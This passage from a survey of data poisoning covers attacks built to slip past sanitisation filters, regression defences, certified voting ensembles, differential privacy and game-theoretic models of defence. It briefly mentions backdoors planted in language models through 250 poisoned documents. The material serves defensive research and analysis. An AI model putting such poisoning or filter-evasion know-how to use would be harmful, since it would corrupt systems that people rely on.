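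Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, observe that someone with enough trusted data could train on it alone and ignore the rest. They consider it an open question whether a small amount is enough to defeat attackers without reducing accuracy. An attacker who corrupts the trusted set can also do especially serious damage.

Stronger regularisation can make poisoning worse. Koh and colleagues prepared false emails to attack a linear SVM with regularisation strength λ = 0.09, then trained the SVM on the poisoned data with λ from 0.009 to 0.9. When the owner first discarded emails far from their class average, the error generally rose with λ. One attack caused an error of at least 18% at λ = 0.09 but below 10% at λ = 0.009. Another still caused an error of 22% at λ = 0.009. They think a heavily penalised model cannot fit both the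 genuine and the false emails, so it fits the genuine ones less well.

Demontis and colleagues had found that strong regularisation reduced the damage. Koh and colleagues note that those experiments used no filter and had few training examples relative to the number of features. The shortage of examples probably explains little of the difference in results, since the email data also had fewer examples (4,137) than features (5,116). The attackers' knowledge may matter more, because Demontis and colleagues optimised the false images for each classifier, whereas the false emails stayed the same when λ changed.

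### Robust estimators

Using medians instead of averages protected the midpoint classifier with almost no loss of accuracy, but that classifier had only one feature. Suppose that 1% of a class's examples are false and each feature follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The attacker can shift the median of any one feature by only about 0.013, but shifting every feature at once moves the centre of the class by that amount times the square root of the number of features, which is 0.13 for 100 features and 1.3 for 10,000. Koh and colleagues report that many traditional robust estimators have this weakness. One of their text collections has 89,527 features.

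Newer estimators avoid this growth if the clean data satisfy certain assumptions. One of them, SEVER, first trains a model and calculates the gradient of the loss for each training example, which describes how that example would shift the parameters. It then searches for a direction in which the gradients vary unusually strongly, removes the examples responsible and retrains. This test can detect a group of false examples that all shift the parameters the same way, even if none of them has an extreme value in any single feature.

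### Filters and attacks that pass them

A filter discards suspicious examples before training, which limits how much harm each remaining false example can do. In the midpoint example, one false value of 100 moved the first class's average from 0 to 1. If the owner discards every value above 3 in that class, only about one genuine value in 740 is lost, but the attacker needs about 50 false values of 3 to move the average as far. The filter still cannot remove false values that lie within the normal range.

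Koh and colleagues tested five common filters on linear SVMs. The filters discarded examples that were far from their class average, far from that average along the line joining the two class averages, poorly fitted by a preliminary model, outside the main directions of variation, or far from their nearest neighbours. The attacker could add false examples equal to 3% of the clean data, and the owner discarded 5% of each class. Every existing attack the researchers tried failed against these filters because it had not been designed to avoid them.

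Attacks designed to pass all five filters raised test error from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews and from 3% to 24% on Enron emails. On ten classes of handwritten digits, they raised the error from 7.5% to 15.2% with the first filter and to 13.7% with the preliminary-model filter. The nearest-neighbour filter failed because false examples that lie close together do not look isolated. Filters based on class averages are harder to distort with 3% false data, but they still accept harmful examples within their limits.

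These attackers knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method. Without the test data, the two strongest attacks still raised the error on the Enron emails to 16.5% and 19.0%. The preliminary-model filter prevented much more damage when the owner used a different loss function or stopped training earlier than the attacker expected. The attacks were also less effective on two easier tasks, distinguishing the digit 1 from 7 and dogs from fish.

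Koh and colleagues doubt that better anomaly detectors would solve the problem. Even a detector with a perfect model of the clean data must accept values that genuine examples could plausibly have, and an attacker can add many examples with such values on the same side of the average.

### Stealthy poisoning in regression

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, found a similar weakness in regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. Their attacker balanced the harm to the model against the risk of detection and did not know which defence the owner used. They tested the Huber loss, TRIM and SEVER as defences on data about loans, heart disease, house prices and the energy use of appliances. The Huber loss gives large errors less weight than the usual squared error does, and TRIM repeatedly refits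 the model to the examples with the smallest errors.

When the attack prioritised avoiding detection, most defences left the model with a larger error than it would have had with no defence. Some defences also increased the error under the most aggressive attacks once more than about 15% of the data was false. TRIM and similar methods assume that false examples have the largest errors. If enough false examples have already pulled the model towards them, the genuine examples have the larger errors and the defence discards those instead. In one artificial example, TRIM began to miss false examples when they made up about 24% of the data, even though it was given the number of false examples.

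Without a defence, false examples that were harder to detect also did less harm, so the attacker needed more of them. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that an attacker could realistically falsify a large share of the data when it comes from many identical sensors, because one security flaw may give the attacker control of them all.

BayesClean is a defence that estimates how uncertain the model's predictions are and rejects examples that fall outside a band around those predictions. The band widens when the data fit the model poorly, and the model's owner does not have to guess how many examples are false. BayesClean did better than most of the other defences when more than 20% to 30% of the data was false, and about as well when less was. For neural networks, it sometimes increased the error. The attack used in the tests was not designed to defeat BayesClean, so an attacker who knew about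 it might do more damage.

### Voting among separately trained models

An owner can guarantee a prediction without identifying which training examples are false. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into k separate parts, trains one classifier on each, and gives every input the label with the most votes. A fixed calculation on each example's content assigns it to a part, so adding or removing one example affects only one classifier.

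Suppose 50 spam filters vote on an email, and 32 of them label it legitimate and 18 spam. Each false example can change at most one vote, which reduces the lead of 14 by two. Seven false examples can therefore produce a tie at most. If ties count as "legitimate", the label is certain to survive seven additions or removals. If ties count as "spam", it is certain to survive only six. In general the certificate is

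(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down,

after subtracting one from the lead if a tie would go to the runner-up. Replacing an example counts as two changes.

More voters make larger certificates possible, but each voter has less data and so makes more mistakes. The table shows results for handwritten digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs. The last column gives the number of changes at which half of the test images are still both correctly labelled and certified.

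| Data and permitted changes | Voters | Accuracy of one voter | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, any change | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits, any change | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs, any change | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs, any change | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs, any change | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
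| Photographs, labels only | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| Photographs, labels only | 250 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
| Photographs, labels only | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |

For the digits, going from 1,200 to 3,000 voters lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and raised the certificate by 61 changes, but for the photographs, going from 50 to 250 voters lowered both. Accuracy falls much less if the attacker can change only labels, because all the voters can learn image features from the whole collection without its labels, and only the labels have to be divided among them.

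Data are harder to divide among voters when the classifier uses connections between items. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) found that when the connections were simply divided among more than about 30 voters, the vote was less accurate than a network that ignored connections. The paper's own method restored accuracy to about 70% to 80%.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that voting also protects against backdoors, provided that the trigger would not work without poisoned training data. But the number of poisoned documents covered by the guarantee can never exceed half the number of voting models. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in language models with 250 poisoned documents. To guarantee a prediction against that many, an owner would have to train at least 500 models.

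Voting may stop real attacks that are larger than the certificate covers. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested an existing attack that altered 10% of the preference data used to train a small language model. Depending on the target and the settings, the attack succeeded 9% to 47% of the time against a single model and 0% to 3% of the time against a vote of 20 models. An attack designed to defeat the vote might succeed more often.

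### How many voters does an owner need?

According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), voting may be close to the best possible defence. The conjecture is that if even the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to label an input accurately, then no method trained on N examples can tolerate much more than N/n false ones. An owner with 50,000 examples and a learner that needs 1,000 could train 50 voters and obtain certificates against up to 25 false examples, about half the conjectured limit of about 50. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the certificates by using each example to train several voters, according to a fixed pattern.

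Levine and Feizi's certificate assumes that a single false example can change a voter's answer, which is too pessimistic for voters with low training sensitivity. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculate how many labels an attacker would have to change to alter each vote. Suppose three voters all label an email legitimate, and changing their answers would take 5, 8 and 20 altered labels. The attacker has to change two of these answers, which takes at least 13 altered labels, so the result is certain to survive 12, whereas the older calculation guarantees only that it survives one.

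They obtain these numbers exactly for very strongly regularised SVMs, which give every training example the same weight. An input's score is therefore its total similarity to the examples of one class minus its total similarity to those of the other. The most effective attack changes the labels that contribute most to the current answer. If the total score is 100 and no label contributes more than 2, each change lowers the score by at most 4, so the attacker needs at least 26 changes to make it negative.

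With this method, fewer voters sometimes gave better guarantees. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, ten strongly regularised voters had a median certificate of 219 label changes, compared with 173 for 1,000 voters. A single SVM trained on all the data could certify some predictions against up to 1,000 changed labels, or 2% of the training set, while Levine and Feizi's method could certify none beyond 500.

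Mohgaonkar and colleagues conclude that dividing the data can waste the robustness of a stable training method. Their results cover only changes to labels, and the exact certificates apply to infinitely wide neural networks, which real networks only approximate. They acknowledge that such strong regularisation may not give the best accuracy on clean data, although they found it competitive.

### Differential privacy

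Differential privacy limits the effect of any one record by adding randomness to the training algorithm. If an algorithm has privacy level ε, changing one record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, and changing k records multiplies it by at most e^(kε). Suppose ε is 0.1 and a filter trained on clean data has a 1% chance of blocking a certain email. An attacker who changes ten records can raise that chance to at most 2.7%. With 47 changed records, the limit exceeds 100% and offers no protection.

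One way to achieve this is to choose a classifier at random, giving lower probability to candidates with more training errors. Suppose filter A makes 100 fewer errors than filter B on 10,000 emails, and the algorithm chooses each filter with probability proportional to e^(−t × errors). Changing one email alters each filter's error count by at most one, so the privacy level is 2t. The table shows how often the algorithm chooses A before and after an attacker changes 60 emails in the most harmful way, leaving B with 20 fewer errors than A.

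| t | Privacy level ε | A chosen, clean data | A chosen, after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 73% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | more than 99.9% | 12% |

If A is also one percentage point more accurate than B on new emails, the stronger privacy at t = 0.01 lowers accuracy by about 0.27 points on average when nobody attacks. Under attack, it reduces the average accuracy loss from 0.88 points to 0.55. These figures come from a simple calculation, and the loss for a real classifier depends on the data, the candidates and the training method. Differential privacy also limits the influence of genuine records, so a filter may learn less from rare kinds of email.

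### The lowest error any learner can guarantee

No training method can remove the threat completely. Hanneke and colleagues derived the lowest error that a learner can guarantee when an attacker knows the target input and can replace a share η of the training examples. This error depends on the complexity of the class of rules the learner considers, measured by its VC dimension d. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination. Rules that label every number above some threshold as spam have a VC dimension of 1, and linear classifiers with m features have a VC dimension of m + 1.

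If some rule in the class labels every input correctly, the lowest error that a learner can guarantee is proportional to dη. Suppose d = 10 rare kinds of email each make up 1% of the traffic, and the class of rules allows either label for each kind. An attacker who can replace η = 1% of the training emails can remove nearly all the examples of the same kind as the target email, which leaves the learner without evidence about its label. About dη = 10% of emails are vulnerable to this attack.

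The learner that achieves this rate may have to combine several rules into a classifier outside the original class. For linear classifiers, Hanneke and colleagues also found a method that produces a single linear classifier, but the upper bound on that classifier's error grows in proportion to d³η.

In noisy problems even the best rule makes mistakes, and an attacker can greatly increase the error of a learner that makes no random choices. Suppose a learner predicts tosses of a fair coin by choosing whichever side has come up more often. The best possible error is 50%. After many tosses the share of heads is very close to one half, so an attacker who can alter 1% of the tosses can make the learner predict either side. If the attacker always picks the wrong side, the error approaches 100%. Hanneke and colleagues proved that for every learner without random choices, there is a problem where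 an attack raises the learner's error to at least twice that of the best rule.

Chornomaz and colleagues proved in 2025 that random choices avoid this failure. Suppose the learner draws a threshold at random between 40% and 60%, and predicts heads if the share of heads is above it. An attacker who alters 1% of the tosses can move the share for the fair coin only to 49% or 51%, which raises the error from 50% to 55%. With many tosses, the error for any coin is at most 7.5 percentage points above the best possible.

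A wider range of thresholds would make the learner harder to influence but less accurate on coins that moderately favour one side. The best width is proportional to √η, and so is the remaining excess error. For a class with VC dimension d, Chornomaz and colleagues showed that the lowest excess error is proportional to √(dη), apart from logarithmic factors. Their learner chooses each rule with a probability that falls exponentially with the rule's training errors, as in the example with filters A and B. Ignoring constants, when d = 1, reducing the corrupted share from 1% to 0.01% lowers the error from 1% to 0.01% in a problem without noise. The same reduction lowers the excess error only from 10% to 1% in a noisy problem.

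The random choices do not have to be private. An attacker who wants the learner to miss heads should lower the share of heads as far as possible, whatever the threshold is, so knowing the threshold doesn't help. More generally, Chornomaz and colleagues showed how to construct, for every learner that relies on secret random choices, another with the same guarantee even if the attacker sees its choices before altering the data. This guarantee holds only if the source of the data was fixed before the learner made those choices.

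### Certifying that a label is correct

A filter that lets every email through is perfectly stable, so all its decisions, including those on spam, could be certified against any amount of change to the training data. If 90% of emails are legitimate, it would have a certified accuracy of 90% without catching any spam. Stability certificates are therefore useful only for a classifier that is accurate enough to use, and a spam filter's owner has to check its accuracy on spam and legitimate mail separately.

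In *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) propose a stronger guarantee. Their learner gives each input a label and a number η. The label is guaranteed to be correct if the attacker corrupted at most a share η of the training data and the true rule belongs to the class of rules the learner considers. The learner can withhold the guarantee for uncertain inputs.

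The method relies on the true rule labelling all the uncorrupted examples correctly. If the attacker has corrupted at most a share η of the training set, the true rule is wrong on at most that share. The learner considers every rule in the class that meets this limit. If they all give an input the same label, that label must be correct.

Suppose the training set contains one email with each number of links from 1 to 100. Those with up to 50 links are labelled legitimate and the others spam. The owner knows that the true rule is a threshold on the number of links and that the attacker has corrupted at most three emails. Only thresholds from 47 to just below 54 disagree with at most three labels. These rules all label emails with 47 links or fewer as legitimate and those with 54 or more as spam, so those labels are certain to be correct. The rules disagree on emails with 48 to 53 links, so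 the learner gives no guarantee for them.

An attacker can reduce the number of labels the learner guarantees, but cannot make a guaranteed label wrong while both conditions hold. Balcan and colleagues also prove that no learner can guarantee many more labels than theirs, because when two rules in the class are compatible with the corrupted data but disagree about an input, nobody can tell from the data which rule is true.

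The filter that lets everything through could not offer this guarantee unless the owner already knew that no email was spam. However, the guarantee assumes that the true rule belongs to the class, and this is rarely exactly true of real data. Balcan and colleagues extend the method to noisy problems, where the guarantee is weaker. A guaranteed label can be wrong there, but only if every low-error rule in the class would also get that input wrong.

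## Choosing between accuracy and robustness as a game

Whether a robust classifier is worth the loss in accuracy depends on how often attacks occur and how much harm they do. People weigh up protection against fire and flood in the same way, but an attacker can change plans after learning about the defence.

### Likelihood times loss

*Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI guidance from the US standards institute NIST, defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. If a successful attack on a spam filter would cost $50,000 and has a 10% chance of happening this year, the expected loss is $5,000. A control that halves the chance saves $2,500 a year on average, so it is worth buying only if it costs less than that per year.

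The owner can accept the risk, reduce it, transfer it or avoid it. An owner who accepts it keeps the accurate filter and tolerates an occasional attack. A more robust filter reduces the risk, and so does checking user reports before retraining on them. NIST lists insurance and warranties as ways to transfer risk. The owner could avoid the risk of poisoning altogether by no longer retraining the filter.

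*Cyber risk quantification for adversarial machine learning attacks* (Malik, Muthalagu and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to poisoning and evasion. Running many simulations based on estimated attack likelihoods and ranges of impact gives the owner a distribution of possible losses instead of a single figure.

### Attackers who respond to the defence

Treating the probability of a theft as fixed can mislead an owner when the thief reacts to where the guard stands. In the earlier example of two warehouses, suppose the guard has always stood in the north, where the goods are worth $3,000, so the thief has always gone south and taken $1,000. If the owner moved the guard south, the thief would go north and take $3,000. But an owner going by past break-ins would expect to lose nothing, because they would put the chance of a theft at 100% in the south and zero in the north.

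Terrorism analysts had this argument long before machine learning researchers did. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, criticised the use of such formulas to decide how to protect US infrastructure. In a passage quoted by SecurityInfoWatch, Cox and colleagues recommend a two-level calculation in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses one. Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* quotes the analyst Parnell, who warns that treating an adversary's decisions as random hazards can change the ranking of risks and may underestimate them.

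Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) combine the two approaches in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*. They assume a fixed probability that a given user is an attacker, but let the attacker choose how to behave to avoid detection. This suits an owner who can estimate what share of users are malicious but not what they will do. *On Game-Theoretic Risk Management (Part Three)* (2017) matches the steps of building a game to those of ISO/IEC 27005, an international standard for managing information security risks, so that games can be used within that existing procedure.

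### When should an owner defend?

*When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) models a game in which the defender chooses between an accurate classifier and a robust one, and the attacker decides at the same time whether to attack. The attacker uses evasion and can alter at most a share m of the inputs.

Each classifier has an accuracy on normal inputs, acc, and a lower accuracy on attacked inputs, rob. If a share ρ of all inputs is under attack, the classifier gets this share right:

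(1 − ρ) × acc + ρ × rob

Let Δacc be the accuracy that the robust classifier gives up on normal inputs, and Δrob the accuracy that it gains on attacked ones. The two classifiers do equally well when (1 − ρ)Δacc = ρΔrob, which gives the threshold

ρ* = Δacc / (Δacc + Δrob).

The defender does better with the accurate classifier below this share and with the robust one above it. This assumes that both cost the same to run and that an error on an attacked input is no worse than any other error.

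The attacker pays for every attempt, earns a reward for each success and may suffer a penalty for each failure. Attacking pays if the success rate, 1 − rob, exceeds

μ = (cost + penalty) / (reward + penalty).

For example, if an attempt costs $1, a success earns $10 and a failure costs a further $2, then μ is 3/12, and the attacker needs to succeed more than a quarter of the time.

The outcome depends on where μ lies:

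- If μ is below the success rate against the robust classifier, the attacker always attacks. The defender uses the robust classifier if m is above ρ* and the accurate one if it is below.
- If μ is above the success rate against the accurate classifier, the attacker never attacks, and the defender uses the accurate classifier.
- If μ lies between the two success rates and m is above ρ*, both sides mix. The attacker attacks just often enough to bring the attacked share to ρ*. The defender uses the accurate classifier with probability (μ − (1 − rob₂))/Δrob, where rob₂ belongs to the robust classifier. This is the only equilibrium.
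- If μ lies between the two success rates but m is below ρ*, the defender uses the accurate classifier and the attacker always attacks it.

Samsinger and colleagues expect μ to be close to zero in practice, because attempts take few resources and the law rarely punishes them. The attacker then attacks as much as possible, and the defender's choice depends mainly on m. The researchers also doubt that mixed equilibria matter much outside theory, since a small change in one side's probabilities gives the other side a reason to stop mixing.

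Samsinger and colleagues applied the threshold, the share of attacked images above which a robust network is more accurate overall, to published results for CIFAR-10 photographs. In one pair of networks, robust training had lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2% to 87.3%. The threshold was about 17%, which corresponds to a gain of roughly 39 percentage points on attacked images. If the attacker can alter only 1% of the images, which the researchers consider realistic, the robust network is about 7.4 points less accurate overall than the ordinary one. In another set of results, with several robust networks, the ordinary network was best when attacks made up less than about 10% of the inputs. One robust network was best between 10% and 30%, another was best above 30%, and two others were never best.

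Newer measurements give similar thresholds. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested nine attacks on 181 image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary networks averaged 94.0% accuracy and the defended ones 87.7%. One of the stronger attacks, adapted to each type of network, reduced these figures to 14.5% and 70.5%. The threshold is therefore 6.3/(6.3 + 56.1), or about 10%. The same calculation for ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, gives about 16%.

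### A worked example

The threshold can be much higher when robustness adds little. The accuracies below are for the two classifiers in Al Makdah and colleagues' numerical example, under the attack that widens the second class.

| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.7891 | 0.6857 | 0.1034 |
| Robust | 0.7766 | 0.6947 | 0.0819 |

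The robust classifier scores 0.0125 below the alternative without an attack (0.7766 against 0.7891) and 0.0090 above it under attack (0.6947 against 0.6857). If attacks happened on a fixed share of days, whatever the owner did, the robust classifier would be worthwhile only if that share were above 0.0125/(0.0125 + 0.0090), or 58%.

Suppose the attacker now decides each day whether to attack, and gains in proportion to the accuracy the classifier loses. Let r be the cost of an attack divided by the gain per unit of lost accuracy. If destroying all accuracy were worth $10,000 to the attacker and an attack cost $900, r would be 0.09. An attack is profitable when it lowers accuracy by more than r.

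If r is below 0.0819, attacking is worthwhile against either classifier. The owner therefore expects an attack every day and uses the robust classifier, which gets 69.5% of inputs right, compared with 68.6% for the accurate one. If r is above 0.1034, attacking is never worthwhile, so the owner uses the accurate classifier, which gets 78.9% right.

Between these values, the attacker benefits from attacking the accurate classifier but not the robust one. As in the warehouse game, no fixed pair of choices is stable, so each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options.

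Suppose the owner uses the accurate classifier with probability s. The accuracy an attack destroys is then 0.1034s + 0.0819(1 − s) on average, and the attacker is indifferent when this equals r:

s = (r − 0.0819)/0.0215

For r = 0.09, s is 0.0081/0.0215, or 38%. The attacker attacks on 58% of days because the owner's two classifiers then have the same expected accuracy. It is 0.7766 − 0.5814 × 0.0819 = 0.729 for the robust classifier and 0.7891 − 0.5814 × 0.1034 = 0.729 for the other.

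Within this range, slightly raising r, the penalty for attacking, leaves the attack frequency at 58%, because that frequency depends only on the accuracies of the two classifiers. The owner uses the accurate classifier more often, but the owner's expected accuracy stays at 0.729. Attacks stop only when r exceeds 0.1034.

### The value of committing first

The owner can do much better by making a binding announcement before the attacker decides. The table shows the results for r = 0.09.

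| Owner's announcement | Attacker's response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None; both choose at the same time | Attacks on 58% of days | 0.729 |
| Always the accurate classifier | Attacks | 0.686 |
| Always the robust classifier | Does not attack | 0.777 |
| Accurate on 37.7% of days, robust on the rest | Indifferent; does not attack | 0.781 |
| The same mix | Indifferent; attacks | 0.691 |
| Accurate on 37% of days, robust on the rest | Does not attack | 0.781 |

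The equilibrium mix gives the owner an average accuracy of 0.377 × 0.7891 + 0.623 × 0.7766 = 0.781, assuming the attacker doesn't attack when attacking and not attacking are equally good. If the attacker tossed a coin instead, the owner's average accuracy would fall to 0.736. The owner can avoid relying on this assumption by using the accurate classifier slightly less often. If the owner uses it 37% of the time, an attack would lower average accuracy by 0.08986, which is less than the attack's cost of 0.09, and average accuracy without an attack is still 0.781.

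Most of the benefit comes from announcing the robust classifier, which raises the expected accuracy from 0.729 to 0.777. Mixing adds only 0.46 percentage points and is riskier. If the owner announces the 37% mix but r is really 0.085, the attacker attacks and the accuracy falls to 0.691, whereas the robust classifier alone would still have deterred the attack. The owner would lose 8.5 points, so the mix is worthwhile only if the owner is about 95% sure that r is high enough.

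Real attackers may also misjudge their options, and allowing for their mistakes may help a defender a great deal or hardly at all. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) studied games in which a defender uses deception, comparing commitments designed for a perfectly rational attacker with commitments designed for one who only tends to choose better options. Against attackers with varying degrees of rationality, the second kind did better on average in all 25 versions of one game, by 46% to 175%. In a game with 16 targets based on standard vulnerability scores, however, the average improvement was only about 0.2%.

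Commitment can also overturn the rule that an owner should not defend when m is below ρ*. Suppose the attacker can alter only half of the inputs, below the 58% threshold. If both sides choose at the same time, the owner uses the accurate classifier, the attacker attacks, and accuracy is 0.737. If the owner instead commits to the robust classifier, the attacker is deterred and accuracy is 0.777. In this example, committing to the robust classifier is worthwhile whenever the attacker controls more than 0.0125/0.1034, or about 12%, of the inputs.

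However, the announcement has to be credible. Once the attacker has given up, the owner would gain 1.25 points by quietly switching to the accurate classifier, and an attacker who expects this will not give up. If the attacker can test which classifier is running, a promise to use the robust one is easier to believe. But such tests would ruin a mix, because the attacker could wait for a day when the accurate classifier is in use.

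### Which assumptions drive the result

The most important assumption is which errors the attacker gains from. In the worked example, the attacker gains only from errors that the attack causes. Samsinger and colleagues instead reward the attacker for every error on an attacked input, including those the classifier would have made anyway. Under their assumption, the success rates would be 1 − 0.6857 = 0.3143 and 1 − 0.6947 = 0.3053, and mixing would occur only for r between these values. At r = 0.09, the attacker would always attack, the owner would get 0.695 with the robust classifier, and committing first would bring no benefit.

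The worked example fits a spammer who would send the same advertisement anyway and gains only if the alteration gets more copies through. The rule of Samsinger and colleagues fits a fraudster who would not otherwise submit a transaction and gains from every one the classifier accepts.

If an error under attack harms the owner k times as much as an ordinary error, the threshold becomes Δacc/(Δacc + kΔrob). In the worked example, the threshold falls from 58% to 12% for k = 10, and to 1.4% for k = 100.

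The threshold also depends on the attack. With the other attack Al Makdah and colleagues simulated, the robust classifier gains 1.31 points instead of 0.90, and the threshold is 49%. Against an attacker who can change only the first class's mean, the robust classifier does worse than the accurate one, so the owner should never use it.

The example also assumes that an attack affects every input and that each side knows the other's payoffs. An owner rarely knows what an attack costs or earns the attacker.

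### When openness helps the attacker

Announcing a defence can also make an attack easier. Fenaux and colleagues studied attackers who prepare altered images on a substitute network, without querying the owner's classifier, and then submit them. Most of the attacks worked better when the substitute and the target were both ordinary or both defended. The table shows how often ImageNet classifiers were wrong under one attack.

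| Attacker's substitute | Owner uses an ordinary network | Owner uses a defended network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Defended | 34.8% | 36.4% |

If the owner openly uses a defended network, the attacker uses a defended substitute and the error rate is 36.4%. If the owner secretly uses an ordinary network 21.5% of the time, the error rate is 36.1% whether the attacker's substitute is defended or ordinary. Openness therefore raises the error rate by about a third of a percentage point.

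Fenaux and colleagues repeated the calculation for nine attacks on two collections of photographs, allowing the owner to announce only a single type of network. Announcing it made the owner worse off in 11 of the 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points, and made no difference in the others. Announcing the mix instead would not hurt the owner, as long as the attacker did not learn which network was running, because the attacker's two options are already equally good against the mix.

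In the worked example, committing to the robust classifier helped the owner because it made attacking unprofitable. In the games of Fenaux and colleagues, attacks are free and the attacker always attacks, so announcing the choice can only help the attacker choose a better substitute. *On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Merkle, Samsinger and colleagues, 2024) also found that a rational defender would hide as much as possible. It extended the 2021 game to any number of actions and used 300 measured combinations of accuracy, robustness and computing cost. Attacks that need little computation, such as those using only a few optimisation steps, turned out to be feasible choices for the attacker, although researchers had dismissed them as irrelevant. An owner should therefore check whether attacks cost enough to be deterred before revealing anything about the defence.

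### A game with random projection and sampling

In Alpcan and colleagues' game, the defender decides how to shrink the training data, rather than choosing between two finished classifiers, and the attacker decides how to distort the data. The classifier is a linear SVM, and both players care about its margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest training examples.

The training data form a table with one row for each email and one column for each feature. The defender can shrink the table by random projection, which replaces the columns with fewer columns, each a random combination of the originals, or by sampling, which deletes some of the rows. The attacker adds a distortion to the table and incurs a penalty that reflects the risk of detection.

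Random projection works because it roughly preserves distances. With 1,000 new columns, the theorem that Alpcan and colleagues cite guarantees a probability of more than 99.9% that the squared distance between two given emails changes by at most 20%, regardless of the original number of columns. With 100 new columns, the guaranteed probability is only 10%.

They derive a lower limit on the margin after projection, sampling and distortion:

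(new margin)² ≥ β(1 − φ − 2δ) × (original margin)²

Here φ measures how much the projection distorts the geometry of the data, and it grows as the number of columns falls. The size of the attacker's distortion relative to the data determines δ. The factor β is at least 1 and grows as the defender deletes more rows, since a boundary with fewer examples to separate can have a wider margin. The defender tries to make β(1 − φ − 2δ) large while keeping the table small, and the attacker tries to reduce that quantity without distorting the data too much.

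Under these payoffs, sampling increases the attacker's incentive to distort the data, because β multiplies the damage. Raising δ by 0.1 lowers the limit by 0.2 times the original squared margin if β is 1, and by 0.3 times the original squared margin if β is 1.5. Projection lowers the limit directly through φ and saves computation. In the payoffs as written, it doesn't change what the attacker gains from a given δ. But the definition of δ includes the projection, which may shrink some distortions more than others, so a full solution would have to account for this.

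Alpcan and colleagues state that the game's equilibrium can only be found numerically, but they do not solve for it and report no experiments. For games in which each player's cost is a suitably convex function, they prove that an equilibrium exists both with the full data and after projection, though the two equilibria may differ. The proof does not show that the adversarial learning game meets these conditions. They suggest that shrinking the data provides some robustness, but whether it helps the defender at equilibrium remains open.

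The margin is also a poor substitute for accuracy. A defender who kept only one email from each class might get a very wide margin but a nearly useless filter. In addition, the proof of the limit wrongly assumes that a distortion one tenth as long as the data vector (δ = 0.01) can reduce the vector's squared length by at most 1%. If the distortion points in the opposite direction to the vector, the length falls by 10% and its square by 19%. The true limit is therefore lower than the formula gives, but sampling still helps the attacker for the same reason.

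### The case against robust models

All these games offer the owner only a choice of classifiers or training data. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies can manage the risk more cheaply with other controls. They begin with likelihood times loss. Suppose a share p of inputs comes from attackers, the ordinary model has accuracy A, and the robust model's accuracy is lower by z. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that none succeeds against the robust one. If all errors cost the same, the two models do equally well when

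A × p = z.

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worthwhile. This is a special case of Samsinger and colleagues' threshold, with rob equal to zero for the ordinary model and A − z for the robust one. Bunzel found an average accuracy loss of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10. For a 95% accurate model, a loss of that size is worthwhile only if more than 8% of inputs are attacks.

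Robust training can also require 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as standard training. If this adds D to the training cost and each error costs c, the robust model saves money over n predictions only when n × c × (Ap − z) exceeds D. For example, if A is 95%, p is 10% and z is 7.6 points, then Ap − z is 1.9 points. If each error costs $1 and the extra training costs $100,000, the owner needs about 5.3 million predictions to recover that cost.

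In Raff and colleagues' formula, the benefit of a robust model is Ap − z. For a given p and z, this benefit grows with A, the ordinary model's accuracy, because a more accurate model has more correct predictions for an attacker to spoil. This contradicts their claim that a robust model helps most when the ordinary one is least accurate.

They acknowledge that errors under attack may do far more harm than ordinary ones. A borrower who gets a loan by mistake may still repay it, whereas a fraudster may move the money abroad. If such an error costs 100 times as much, the 8% threshold falls to 0.09%, or about one input in 1,150. The case against robust models is therefore much weaker for a bank's fraud detector than for a system whose errors are all about equally harmful.

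The controls they recommend make attacks harder or less useful:

- An owner can require a credit card or a security key before anyone may use the model.
- Regular retraining can make an attack prepared against the old model fail.
- Experts can check a random sample of predictions to estimate how often attacks occur.
- Digital signatures on training examples and their labels can reveal later tampering.

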